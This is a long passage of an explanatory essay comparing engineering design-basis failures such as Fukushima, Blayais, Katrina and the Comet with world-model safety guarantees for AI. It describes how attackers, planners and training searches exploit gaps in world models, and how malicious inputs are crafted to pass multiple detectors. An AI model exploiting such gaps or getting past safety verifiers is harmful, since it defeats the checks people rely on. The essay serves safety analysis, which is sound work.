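# Natural Hazards and Adversarial Search: Which Engineering Experience Applies to AI Safety Guarantees?

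## What do a design basis and a world-model guarantee promise?

Engineers design a sea wall for an assumed wave height, which they choose from records of past storms or by calculation. They show that the wall will hold against any wave up to that height. The wall's rating is therefore conditional: the land behind the wall will stay dry if no wave exceeds the assumed height. The rating gives no information about higher waves.

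Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want safety guarantees of the same form. They would write a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and then prove that the system stays within acceptable limits in that model. How far the proof applies to the real world depends on how accurately the model describes it.

The height of a wave does not depend on the height of the sea wall, but an AI system may have to work among people who look for whatever its world model left out. The system's own planning, or the training that produced it, can amount to a similar search.

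### Design basis and exceedance

The nuclear industry has established terms for conditional ratings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in the 2022 interim edition of its glossary, defines a facility's design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, by established criteria, so that the facility can withstand them without exceeding authorized limits. Outside nuclear power, the term can likewise mean the conditions and events that engineers design a system to withstand, and show that it withstands. In *Design-basis accident*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, defines the term as an accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect the public.

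Every design basis leaves things out, often on purpose. In the same glossary, the NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* covers accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. *Beyond Design Basis*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, also includes severity, covering events that are less frequent than the design-basis events, more severe, or both. An exceedance occurs when a real event or condition falls outside the design basis. If a seven-metre wave hits a wall rated for five metres, the town floods even though the rating was not false.

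Nuclear regulators want analyses of accident sequences beyond the design basis so that they understand what a design can withstand. The IAEA also has a category of "design extension conditions". Designers analyze these with best-estimate methods, whereas they use conservative methods for design-basis accidents. A plant can thus have a worked-out answer for some events beyond its design basis, but not for events that nobody thought to list.

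### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

The best-known proposal for AI guarantees of this conditional kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper with 17 authors. Their architecture has three parts:

- The **world model** predicts the consequences that each possible output of the AI would have in the world.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
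- The **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

One of their examples is a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the system must be able to verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

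Each part of a guarantee can be weak or strong. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 has no world model, Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data, Level 3 is a model that human experts audit in full, and Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels are various kinds of testing, and the top level is a proof short enough for a person to read and check. For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at Level 8 or above. The two scales are independent, so a Level 10 proof relative to a Level 1 simulator would guarantee only what happens in the simulator.

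Much therefore depends on one clause in their definition. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification, and where feasible it should overapproximate them conservatively. Whoever builds the model must meet this requirement, and the verifier cannot check that they have, because it has only the model to work from.

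### A small example of overapproximation

An overapproximation is a model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. An AI system that is safe against everything the model allows is therefore safe against the real behaviours. Because nobody can model human beings both accurately and intelligibly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling them with nondeterminism. The modeller lists the possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and the proof must cover every one.

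*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) presents a safety argument for a robot arm that shares a workspace with people. The argument relies on an assumption from an industrial standard, DIN EN ISO 13855:2010, that no part of a human body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second. If, for example, the arm needs half a second to stop after its sensors register a person, a hand can travel at most 0.8 metres in that time. A nondeterministic model allows the hand to be anywhere within 0.8 metres of its last known position, without assigning probabilities to those positions. The controller must brake in time to keep the arm out of that whole region. Most of the region is overapproximation, because a worker reaching for a cup will not lunge at the robot, so the arm stops more often than it needs to. A probabilistic model would give ordinary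 movements more weight and might let the arm keep moving.

If somebody trips and falls towards the arm at 2.5 metres per second, they cover 1.25 metres in half a second, which is 0.45 metres more than the model allows. The proof contains no mistake, but it does not apply to this case. The missing speeds are an example of a gap, which is any part of reality that the world model or design basis omits or gets wrong. The framework also assumes that the human does not actively move into hurtful contact with the robot. This is reasonable for an ordinary worker but false for someone who wants to cause an accident.

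### Where the model is wrong

Inside a gap the guarantee has no content. It gives neither a probability of failure nor a limit on the damage.

Recent work suggests that gaps are common, at least in models that AI systems write. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed that large language models could write world models as programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested such models on a small, hand-made benchmark, so its figures are only descriptive. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. In games, the language models tended to add structure that the situation did not support, while in open-ended situations most of them omitted structure that belonged there. A planner cannot make up for these errors by reasoning correctly from the model.

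Yu (2026) surveyed the literature in *Towards Safe World Models* and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), errors in a world model can make a safety filter, a component that blocks dangerous actions, overconfident in the unsafe regions where the filter matters most. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still calls for learned models that people can analyse formally and that agents correct as they go.

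Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the model may be wrong. They answer that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also want the guarantee to reflect uncertainty about the model. In their simple example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification for n steps relative to the model. The system should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 0.905 when ε is one in 10,000 and n is 1,000.

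The formula holds as long as ε is right for the steps the system actually takes. Even a tiny ε estimated from ordinary operation is of little use if something steers the system towards states where the model is wrong.

The proposal also includes a runtime monitor, which compares observations with the model during operation and triggers a fallback when they disagree. The fallback has to suit the use, since switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe. Monitors are one of several ways to limit the harm when a guarantee has a gap, and they help only if the disagreement shows up in the observations early enough for the fallback to work.

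### Exposure and search

A system can reach a gap in its model by exposure, when conditions vary over the years and eventually fall outside what the model covers. Tsunamis, floods and metal fatigue violate engineers' assumptions in this way. They are indifferent hazards, meaning sources of harm whose behaviour does not depend on the defences, so a sea wall being too low does not make a very high wave more likely.

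A system can also reach a gap because something searches for it. A searcher is anything that tries options and keeps those that work. Many searchers also get feedback, which is information from a failed try that improves the next one. *Programming Satan's Computer*, by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, describes an example. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work while its central computers were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with access to a card-encoding machine discovered that he could put somebody else's account number on his own card and withdraw that person's money with his own PIN. He then taught the trick to others. Random damage to a magnetic strip would almost never let a customer withdraw someone else's money, so years of ordinary use would have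 revealed little about the weakness.

The most obvious people searching for an AI system's weaknesses are outside attackers. *False Prophets* (2026) reports that evaluations of world models had mostly measured average-case performance, but that attackers can cause mispredictions 95% of the time in some categories.

The AI system's own planner also searches. It generates many possible courses of action, runs each one through the world model, and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) examines what happens when this search runs longer. In one task, the planner had to steer through a door between two rooms. It drew 300 candidate action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and drew new candidates around those, repeating this for 30 rounds, or 9,000 candidates per problem. The predicted cost kept falling, but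 when the researchers executed the plans in the simulator that stood in for reality, success over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60.

Tian and colleagues explain that some plans get a low predicted cost because they work and others because the model underestimates their cost, and a longer search can collect more of these underestimated plans. The planner found them even though nobody in the experiment intended harm. The researchers could not use predicted cost to pick out the failing plans, because it separated them from the successful ones hardly better than chance. Of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner that they tried, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, and the other six lost 8% or less.

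The third searcher is the training or selection process that produced the AI system. Suppose a developer trains a thousand candidate systems, checks each against the same world model, and keeps the best performer among those that pass. A candidate whose harmful behaviour runs through a gap in the world model will pass, and if the behaviour also improves its score, selection will favour it. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a closely related problem in terms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so when a strong optimizer works against the stand-in. They apply this to safety specifications, and it applies to world models for the same reason.

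### Two engineering disciplines

Safety engineers work to prevent harm from accidents, faults and natural events. They rely on margins, spare components and probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates risk by multiplying the probabilities of events by their consequences. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand uses, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million uses.

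Security engineering is the discipline of preventing deliberate harm. Its practitioners start from a threat model, a stated list of what they assume an attacker can do, see and spend. Somebody who wants both sensors to fail will interfere with both, and the figure of one in a million then has no bearing on the risk. Bruce Schneier's 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* contrasts two computers. Murphy's computer suffers random errors and mistakes, while Satan's computer, a phrase he took from Anderson and Needham, contains an intelligent and malicious adversary who keeps trying new ways to subvert it. Anderson and Needham hoped that the lessons of Satan's computer would also help with the more common problem of programming Murphy's.

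Safety and security overlap. In the IAEA's usage, security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever its cause. A nuclear site needs both and has a design basis for each. The safety design basis covers events such as earthquakes and accidents, and the design-basis threat describes the attackers that the site's guards must be able to defeat. The IAEA defines this threat by the attributes of potential adversaries, both insiders and outsiders, who might attempt theft or sabotage.

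Dalrymple and colleagues place guaranteed safe AI close to safety engineering. They compare AI systems with aircraft and nuclear plants, and they cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But they also expect AI systems to work in places where people or other AIs try to break the safety measures, and in one of their examples, the translation of computer code, the world model includes a threat model. Their proposal therefore leaves open whether engineers' experience with natural hazards or with adversaries is the better guide to how much to rely on a guarantee for an AI system.

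## How do tsunamis, floods and fatigue get past what engineers planned for?

Engineers usually state the assumption behind a flood defence as a return period. The United States Geological Survey's public guide *Floods* defines a 100-year flood as one that a river has a 1% chance of reaching or passing in any given year. A river that had its 100-year flood last year has the same 1% chance of another this year, though the name misleads people by suggesting that such floods come on a schedule.

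### What a return period promises

Let p be the chance of an exceedance in one year. The chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. If p stays the same and the years are independent of each other, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one exceedance in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one 100-year flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Over a century, it is about 63%. The hydrologist Richard Vogel, who gives the century figure as 64% in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, argues against return periods because people mistake a 1% chance in one year for a 1% chance in a hundred years.

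The same formula applies to many sites at once. Suppose a country has 20 nuclear sites on separate rivers and coasts, each protected against a 1,000-year flood, and runs them for 40 years. That makes 800 site-years, so the chance that at least one site has a flood larger than it was designed for is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55%, even if every engineer did the work correctly.

A hazard can exceed the level engineers designed for even when their model of it is right, because somebody chose that level and accepted the risk of anything larger. *100-Year Flood* (Holmes and Dinicola, 2010) explains that in the 1960s the United States government based its flood insurance programme on the flood with a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, because this seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation. Floods above that level are rare but expected.

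The model may also have been wrong or out of date, so that the event was never as rare as the engineers thought. Or the people in charge may have had evidence that the model was wrong and not acted on it. Usually nobody can tell from the event alone which explanation is right, but it is evidence that the model was wrong. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the chance of water topping a wall is 1 in 1,000 per year, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 50. Water then tops the wall within 20 years. The chance of that was 2% at the lower rate and 33% at the higher one, so by Bayes' rule the engineer should now be about 65% sure that the estimate was wrong.

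Estimates of this kind are often weak because the data contain few of the rare events that matter. According to the USGS guide, hydrologists need at least ten years of records to calculate a recurrence interval, and they trust longer records more. But a ten-year record has only about a 10% chance of containing a 100-year flood. Hydrologists have to extrapolate from smaller floods, and one very large flood can change the estimate considerably. USGS therefore updates its estimates as new data arrive.

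### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's Pacific coast, near the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. According to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operating reactors shut down automatically. The plant lost all its outside power, but the emergency diesel generators started as intended and supplied enough electricity to keep the reactors safe.

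The tsunami then flooded many of the power panels and stopped every emergency diesel generator except at Unit 6. All the cooling that ran on alternating current failed. Units 1 to 3 also lost direct current, their remaining cooling systems shut down one after another, and all three reactors melted down. The wave was nearly 50 feet (about 15 metres) high, according to *IAEA*, a Los Angeles Times story on the IAEA's preliminary findings.

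Spare generators, like the paired sensors described earlier, help only if they fail independently, and seawater in their rooms can stop them all at once. The IAEA's expert mission concluded that the plant had insufficient defence in depth against tsunamis. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not lead to an accident.

The mission noted that the designers had considered tsunamis both when they evaluated the site and when they designed the plant. But they planned for too low a wave, and the mission found that the Japanese had underestimated the tsunami hazard at several sites.

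By its own account, TEPCO had also kept studying the question. In 2006 it reported on an experimental analysis of tsunami probabilities that used the Fukushima sites as its example. In 2007 and 2008 it compared its assumed tsunami height with Fukushima Prefecture's estimate and with a height it calculated from a wave source defined by Ibaraki Prefecture. Neither exceeded TEPCO's figure. The company also ran a trial calculation based on a 2002 opinion from the Earthquake Headquarters, a government body that assesses earthquake risks, to decide internally how to handle that opinion.

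The IAEA published its final report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, in 2015. According to International Business Times, the authorities had known of the threat from earthquakes and tsunamis, and the IAEA criticised TEPCO for not acting on warnings. Press coverage reposted by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities, adds that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to increased estimates of the tsunami height, and that the regulator, NISA, did not require it to act promptly. The report attributed this partly to a belief, reinforced over decades in Japan, that the plants' technical design was robust enough to protect them against the risks that people had postulated.

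TEPCO had some reason to ask for more study, since the estimates disagreed and two of the comparisons had supported the existing figure. But a study takes years, and interim measures can reduce the plant's exposure in the meantime. The IAEA also found that vital equipment such as the diesel generators and battery rooms lacked protection. Sealing those rooms would not have kept the sea off the site, but it might have kept the cooling working after the site flooded.

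The Fukushima disaster therefore resulted from a wrong model, not just a rare event. TEPCO had evidence suggesting this before the tsunami. It is fairer to say that the company failed to act on the evidence than that it ignored it.

### Blayais: the combination that the rule left out

The French nuclear plant at Blayais stands on the Gironde estuary, where river floods, tides and Atlantic storms can all raise the water. Its designers in the 1970s considered 4.0 metres above the national reference level an enhanced level of safety, and they set the base of the plant at 4.5 metres. On the night of 27 December 1999, a severe storm drove waves over the dikes. The water flooded the basements of two fuel buildings, and two of the four units had to shut down, according to EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, an account of the French parliament's follow-up. The event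 was rated level 2 on the international scale for nuclear incidents, which runs up to 7, and it did not compromise the overall safety of the plant.

The French flood rule shows what kind of gap this was. As the French nuclear regulator, ASNR, sets it out, engineers at an estuary site had to calculate three water levels and protect the site against the highest:

- a 1,000-year river flood together with a very high tide;
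- the highest known river flood, or the 100-year flood if that is higher, together with the collapse of the most dangerous dam or other retaining structure and a moderate tide;
- a 1,000-year storm surge together with a very high tide.

These severe combinations account for hazards arriving together, but all three describe only the water level and omit the waves that wind raises on top of it. A storm that produces a surge also produces wind, so surge and waves are not independent. *Renforcement de la protection contre l'inondation du front de Gironde*, a paper by Aelbrecht, Benoit and Allilaire on the strengthened sea wall, reports that the key role of wind waves led the plant's operator, EDF, to review the extreme loads it had assumed.

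Storms had flooded the area in 1981, and an official report published the next year warned that it "would be dangerous to underestimate" the combined effect of tide and storm. The report also mentioned that the wind had formed real waves on the flooded plain. Blayais is mainly a case of a wrong model, since the rule omitted a physical process, but the report had recorded that process close to the plant 17 years before the plant flooded.

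### New Orleans: walls that failed below their rating

At Fukushima and Blayais, the water exceeded what the engineers had planned for. During Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, some of the flood walls in New Orleans collapsed under loads they should have withstood. The Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Admits Design Flaws in New Orleans Levees* covers the investigation by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the walls. The main breaches at the 17th Street, London Avenue and Industrial canals occurred while the water was still several feet below the tops of the walls.

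Each of these walls was a concrete barrier on top of an earth bank, held by steel sheets driven into the soil. At 17th Street, a 465-foot section gave way, and investigators blamed weak clay soils combined with tilting of the wall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army Corps Report Details 17th Street Levee's Failure*. At London Avenue, a gap opened along the base of the wall and let water saturate the sand underneath, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Sees Design Issue in Failures of Levees*. The canal breaches eroded to well below sea level, so water from Lake Pontchartrain kept flowing into the city after the storm surge fell.

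A rating combines an estimate of the load with an estimate of the strength. The storm produced no wave at these canals higher than the engineers had assumed, but their estimate of the ground's strength was wrong.

In other parts of the city the same storm did exceed the design. Record surge combined with long waves devastated the levees there, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, a trade-press summary of the Corps' main investigation. The designers had worked to a "Standard Project Hurricane" that they defined in 1965. The protection was also incomplete in places, some structures were lower than the authorised height, and some levees contained soil that eroded easily. The investigators judged that overtopping and extensive flooding were inevitable, but that a complete system at its authorised height would have reduced the losses. They also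 found that the designers had given little thought to what would happen if a storm exceeded the design.

Hurricane Katrina produced both kinds of failure. Where the surge was higher than the design allowed, Katrina comes closer than any of the other cases to a rare event that engineers expect occasionally, although nobody can say exactly how rare it was. The failures at the drainage canals happened because the engineers' model was wrong.

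### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet entered service on 2 May 1952 as the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service. To make jet engines economical, it had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, so the difference in air pressure between the inside and outside of the cabin was about 50% greater than usual. Every flight pressurized the cabin and then released the pressure. Repeated loading can break metal at a stress it would easily withstand once, a process called fatigue.

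The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) explains why engineers did not expect the cabin to fail from fatigue. British rules required a cabin to survive twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times the working pressure and tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. The company, the British certifying body and other experts all believed that a cabin undamaged by this one large load would not fail from fatigue under the thousands of smaller loads it would meet in service.

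By 1952 engineers had begun to doubt this, and in 1953 the certifying body proposed that manufacturers also pressurise cabins 15,000 times. De Havilland responded by taking the front section of a Comet cabin, which it had already used for the high-pressure tests, and repeatedly applying the working pressure. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 applications. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company hoped for a life of about 10,000, so the result seemed to leave an ample margin.

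On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services, and a committee reviewed the possible causes. It considered fatigue mainly in the wings and thought fire the most likely cause. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin. Engineers made many modifications, which the chairman of the certifying body said covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Flights resumed on 23 March, and sixteen days later another Comet, which had made 900 flights, crashed near Naples.

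The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a whole Comet into a tank of water and pumped more water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. Water compresses very little, so a cabin full of it splits when it fails, whereas one full of air would explode like a 500-pound bomb and destroy the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and the cabin failed after 1,830 simulated ones, a total of 3,060. The crack had started at the corner of a window. The tank could not reproduce every source of fatigue, so the head of the structures department thought the total was equivalent to about 2,500 real flights.

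#### Why the earlier test misled its makers

De Havilland's cabin section had lasted about six times as long as the aircraft tested in the tank. The inquiry's best explanation was that earlier high-pressure tests had strengthened the section. Stress in a pressurised cabin peaks at the corners of openings. De Havilland calculated about 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. The research centre estimated about 43,000 at the very edge, and the metal breaks at roughly 65,000.

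At double pressure the stress at the edge would have been 86,000 if the metal had remained elastic, so the skin should have torn. Instead the metal at the corner stretched slightly and stayed stretched, while the skin around it sprang back when the pressure came off. This lowered the stress at the corner on every later pressurisation. The test section had been loaded twice to double pressure and nearly 20 times to between single and double pressure. The aircraft in the tank and those in ordinary passenger service had never experienced more than one and a third times the working pressure. The strength test had therefore made the test section stronger than the aircraft that carried passengers.

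The inquiry called this only a partial explanation and named other problems. The test section was not a complete cabin, so the engineers had to close its open end with a stiff wall, close enough to the windows to alter the stresses there. Fatigue life also varies between cabins. Experience suggested that, at high stress, the strongest of a set of nominally identical structures could last at least nine times as long as the weakest, and one test cannot show where in that range its specimen lies. If the section that lasted 18,000 cycles had been the strongest of its kind, the weakest cabin would have failed at 2,000 or earlier. A single specimen could not have justified a life of 10,000 flights, even without the overloading.

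Walter Tye, the certifying body's chief technical officer, was not entirely convinced that fatigue was to blame. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical life was 3,000. The researchers answered that the longest of the three lives (900, 1,290 and 3,060) was just over three times the shortest, well within the expected scatter. The wreckage recovered from Elba also showed signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of a cabin roof window, and nobody could name another cause that fitted. The court accepted fatigue as the cause at Elba but could give no positive answer for Naples, because the wreckage there was beyond salvage, as the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955).

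The court blamed nobody, because de Havilland had followed what was then regarded as good engineering practice. The Comet is therefore a clear case of engineers relying on a wrong model. De Havilland's own test had ended with a fatigue crack at a window corner, which was a hint of the problem, but the engineers read the result as evidence of a long life.

### How much of this was chance?

Chance played a smaller part in these failures than people often suggest when they say that nature, unlike an attacker, gets past a defence only by chance. It set the date of the earthquake off Japan and of the storm over the Gironde, and it influenced which Comet broke first, since small differences in the thickness of the metal or around a bolt hole could shorten a cabin's life. But every early Comet had high stress at its window corners, and every plant behind a sea wall that is too low is vulnerable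 before any flood arrives.

In the formula, people influence p when they decide how high to build, what to include in the model and whether to act on a warning, while chance determines whether the event comes in year 3 or year 300. A site with a true exceedance rate of 1 in 50 per year has a 45% chance of at least one exceedance in 30 years. A better wall that brings the rate down to 1 in 1,000 reduces that chance to about 3%, even though the sea is just as random.

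A town that knowingly chose protection against a flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year has made no mistake when a larger one arrives, even though somebody can always say afterwards that the wall should have been higher. People are responsible for a gap in their plans if they knew about it or could have found it with the knowledge of the time. By that standard, the Comet's designers bear relatively little blame and TEPCO bears a lot.

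### Why repairs last

Natural hazards do not adapt to repairs, so fixing one weakness removes its risk without making the others more likely to cause a failure. Suppose a plant has five separate weaknesses, each with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a failure in any year. The yearly risk is about 1%, and repairing one weakness lowers it to about 0.8%. For the same reason, past records remain a guide to the future after the repair.

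After the flood at Blayais, the French regulator asked EDF to reassess the flood risk at all its nuclear plants. According to ASNR, the revised calculations also covered flooding from intense rainfall, the failure of water-retaining structures, rising groundwater and, on the coast, tidal waves. The engineers thus went well beyond the gap that the storm had revealed. Vial and Rebour (2007) write in *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* that the flood called into question the basis on which France protected its plants.

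De Havilland planned to lower the stress throughout the Comet's cabin, not just at the corners that had cracked. The court expected the company to have to test two complete cabins, one under steady loads and one under repeated loads, so that the strength test could no longer distort the result of the fatigue test. Later tests on another Comet fuselage showed that the wider reduction in stress was necessary. Engineers repaired cracks as they grew at the window corners, and nine of the 16 reached the point where sudden extension seemed imminent. Cracks appeared at so many corners because the stress was high at all of them, not because repairing one corner shifted the cracking to another.

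A repair prevents another failure only if it fixes the actual cause. The modifications after the Elba crash left the cabin as it was, and the second aircraft broke up within weeks. Lessons from one plant also have to reach others. More than 11 years before the tsunami at Fukushima, the Blayais flood showed that water from outside could get into a nuclear plant that its designers considered safe. According to press coverage of the IAEA's final report on Fukushima, unlikely external events with severe consequences had still not been considered sufficiently.

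### When the hazard itself changes

The formula assumes that p is the same every year, which is only approximately true for floods. USGS lists dams and urban development among the human changes that alter how often a river floods. Paving over land affects small, frequent floods most, because in a very large flood the soil is already saturated and rain runs off fields almost as it does off streets.

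Climate change affects rare floods too, because warmer air can hold more moisture and so produce heavier rain. Suppose the yearly chance of what was once the 100-year flood rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 30 years. The chance of at least one such flood in that time is then about 36%, compared with 26% if the yearly chance had stayed at 1%. A flood wall that was high enough when it was built can therefore become too low without any design error or damage. Engineers calculated its height from records of a climate that no longer exists, and a longer record does not necessarily help if its older years are misleading.

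Engineers can deal with changing flood risk by re-estimating flood levels at intervals, comparing new floods with the old predictions, and leaving room to raise the wall. The change comes from the atmosphere and the land, and a higher wall would not affect it.

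## What changes when something is searching for the gap?

Suppose an AI system runs a chemical plant using a million possible commands, numbered from 000000 to 999999. The world model behind the plant's safety guarantee correctly predicts the effects of every command except 483920, which releases toxic gas but is harmless in the model. The gap in the guarantee is one command in a million.

### One dangerous command in a million

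If commands reach the plant at random, the formula for floods applies, with p equal to one in a million. The probability of receiving the dangerous command at least once is 0.1% in a thousand commands and 63% in a million. At a hundred commands a day, the plant would take about 27 years to receive a million.

Even without clues, a searcher can do better by never trying the same command twice. It will then find the gap within a million tries, and after about half a million on average. A computer that has a copy of the controller and tests a thousand commands a second can try them all in about 17 minutes.

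Feedback matters far more than speed. If the searcher learns after each failed try whether the dangerous command has a higher or lower number, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with every try. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 tries are enough. Even a searcher that can only tell when a single digit is right needs at most 60 tries, because it can settle the six digits one after another with at most ten tries each.

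| How commands are chosen | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 0.1% chance of hitting the gap |
| 1,000,000 at random | 63% chance of hitting the gap |
| In order, with no feedback | Gap found after 500,000 tries on average |
| One digit at a time, with feedback on each digit | Gap found within 60 tries |
| Halving the range with every try | Gap found after about 20 tries |

Making the gap rarer protects well against chance but does little against a searcher with good feedback. If one command in a billion were dangerous instead of one in a million, random commands would take a thousand times as long to hit it, while the halving search would need 30 tries instead of 20.

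Real systems seldom give such clear feedback. If command 483919 gives no information about what 483920 does, the searcher has to try the commands one by one. The rarity of the gap then still protects the plant, as long as tries are slow, expensive or limited in number.

Once a searcher has found the dangerous command, it can repeat it in a single try and tell others about it, as the criminal with the card-encoding machine did. Repairs also achieve less against a searcher. Suppose five of the million commands are dangerous and the operator fixes one. The probability that a thousand random commands include a dangerous one falls from 0.5% to 0.4%, so the repair removes a fifth of the risk from random commands. Someone willing to try all million commands will still find a dangerous one.

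### Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000

Engineers rarely depend on a single barrier. Suppose instead that every command produces some gas, and that a valve and a scrubber can each stop it from escaping. The valve fails on commands that begin with 483, and the scrubber fails on commands that end in 920. Each barrier fails on one command in 1,000, the failures are independent, and gas escapes only on command 483920. If commands are random, both barriers fail together once in a million commands, as before.

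A searcher who can see whether the valve has closed needs far fewer than a million tries. It varies the first three digits until the valve stays open, then keeps 483 and varies the last three. Each stage takes at most 1,000 tries. Even if it picks digits at random and doesn't keep track of what it has tried, it needs about 2,000 tries on average.

The probability that both barriers fail by chance is the product of their separate probabilities, but the effort this searcher needs to defeat both is only the sum of the efforts needed for each. A third barrier of the same quality would make an accidental release a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, but the searcher would need only another 1,000 tries to defeat it.

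This works only if the searcher can see how each barrier responds and can keep the valve open while it works on the scrubber. If it learns only whether gas escaped, it has to search all million possibilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the multiplication rule in discussing how to get stronger bounds from tests. One of their examples is a self-driving car that detects objects with different sensors. Fog and glare do not select the moments when every sensor is weak, so the rule fits that case reasonably well, provided the sensors' failures are independent.

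Their other example is a group of different models that detect malicious inputs to a generative AI system. The rule is less reliable there because people write malicious inputs to get past the detectors. If two detectors fail independently on ordinary inputs, engineers can calculate how often both will miss something by chance. The same calculation implies that about a thousand out of a billion possible inputs get past both, and an attacker needs only one of them.

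Safety margins lose value for a similar reason. Suppose the daily load on a wall is normally distributed with a mean of 100 units and a standard deviation of 10. A wall rated at 130 will face a larger load about once in 740 days, and a wall rated at 150 about once in 3.5 million days. The extra 20 units make an accidental failure roughly 4,700 times rarer, but someone who can choose the load has to push only 15% harder to break the wall.

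### The condition behind (1 − ε)ⁿ

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for a guarantee with an imperfect model, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step and n is the number of steps. This bound also treats errors as random. If ε is one in a million and n is 10,000, the bound is about 99%.

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and at each later step with at least that probability if it has been right so far. These probabilities multiply, so the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The proof applies as long as the model stays right. The errors do not have to be independent, but ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step in whatever situation the system's earlier actions have produced.

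To estimate ε, engineers would probably compare the model with records of ordinary operation. They would need about three million steps without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of such a run. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate might no longer hold if human drivers began to drive more aggressively around these cars.

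In the chemical plant, the measured ε can stop applying even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the engineers measured ε correctly, and ordinary operation hits the gap once in a million commands. They then search for the policy, or rule for picking commands, that gives the highest output in the model. If the model also wrongly predicts that command 483920 doubles production, the search will select a policy that sends 483920 at every opportunity. The verifier will approve it because the command is harmless in the model. The model is now certain to be wrong at the first step, so the plant's chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely is zero, although the formula with the measured ε still gives 99%.

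Milder cases are also bad. If the chosen policy sends the dangerous command ten times as often as ordinary operation did, the chance of 10,000 safe steps falls from 99% to 90%. It falls to 37% at a hundred times as often, and to below 0.01% at a thousand times.

The direction of the model's error matters. If the model had wrongly predicted that command 483920 halves production, the policy would have avoided the command and the error would have done no harm. A search for the best policy therefore selects for errors that make a command look better than it is.

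The formula still holds if ε is right for the steps that the chosen policy takes. Dalrymple and colleagues also advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. To get ε right, engineers can measure it while the chosen policy is running, but this is unattractive when an error means a gas release. They can also try to prove that ε holds for every command and not just on average. Such a bound holds for any policy, but a single command like 483920 is enough to make it false.

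### The optimizer's curse

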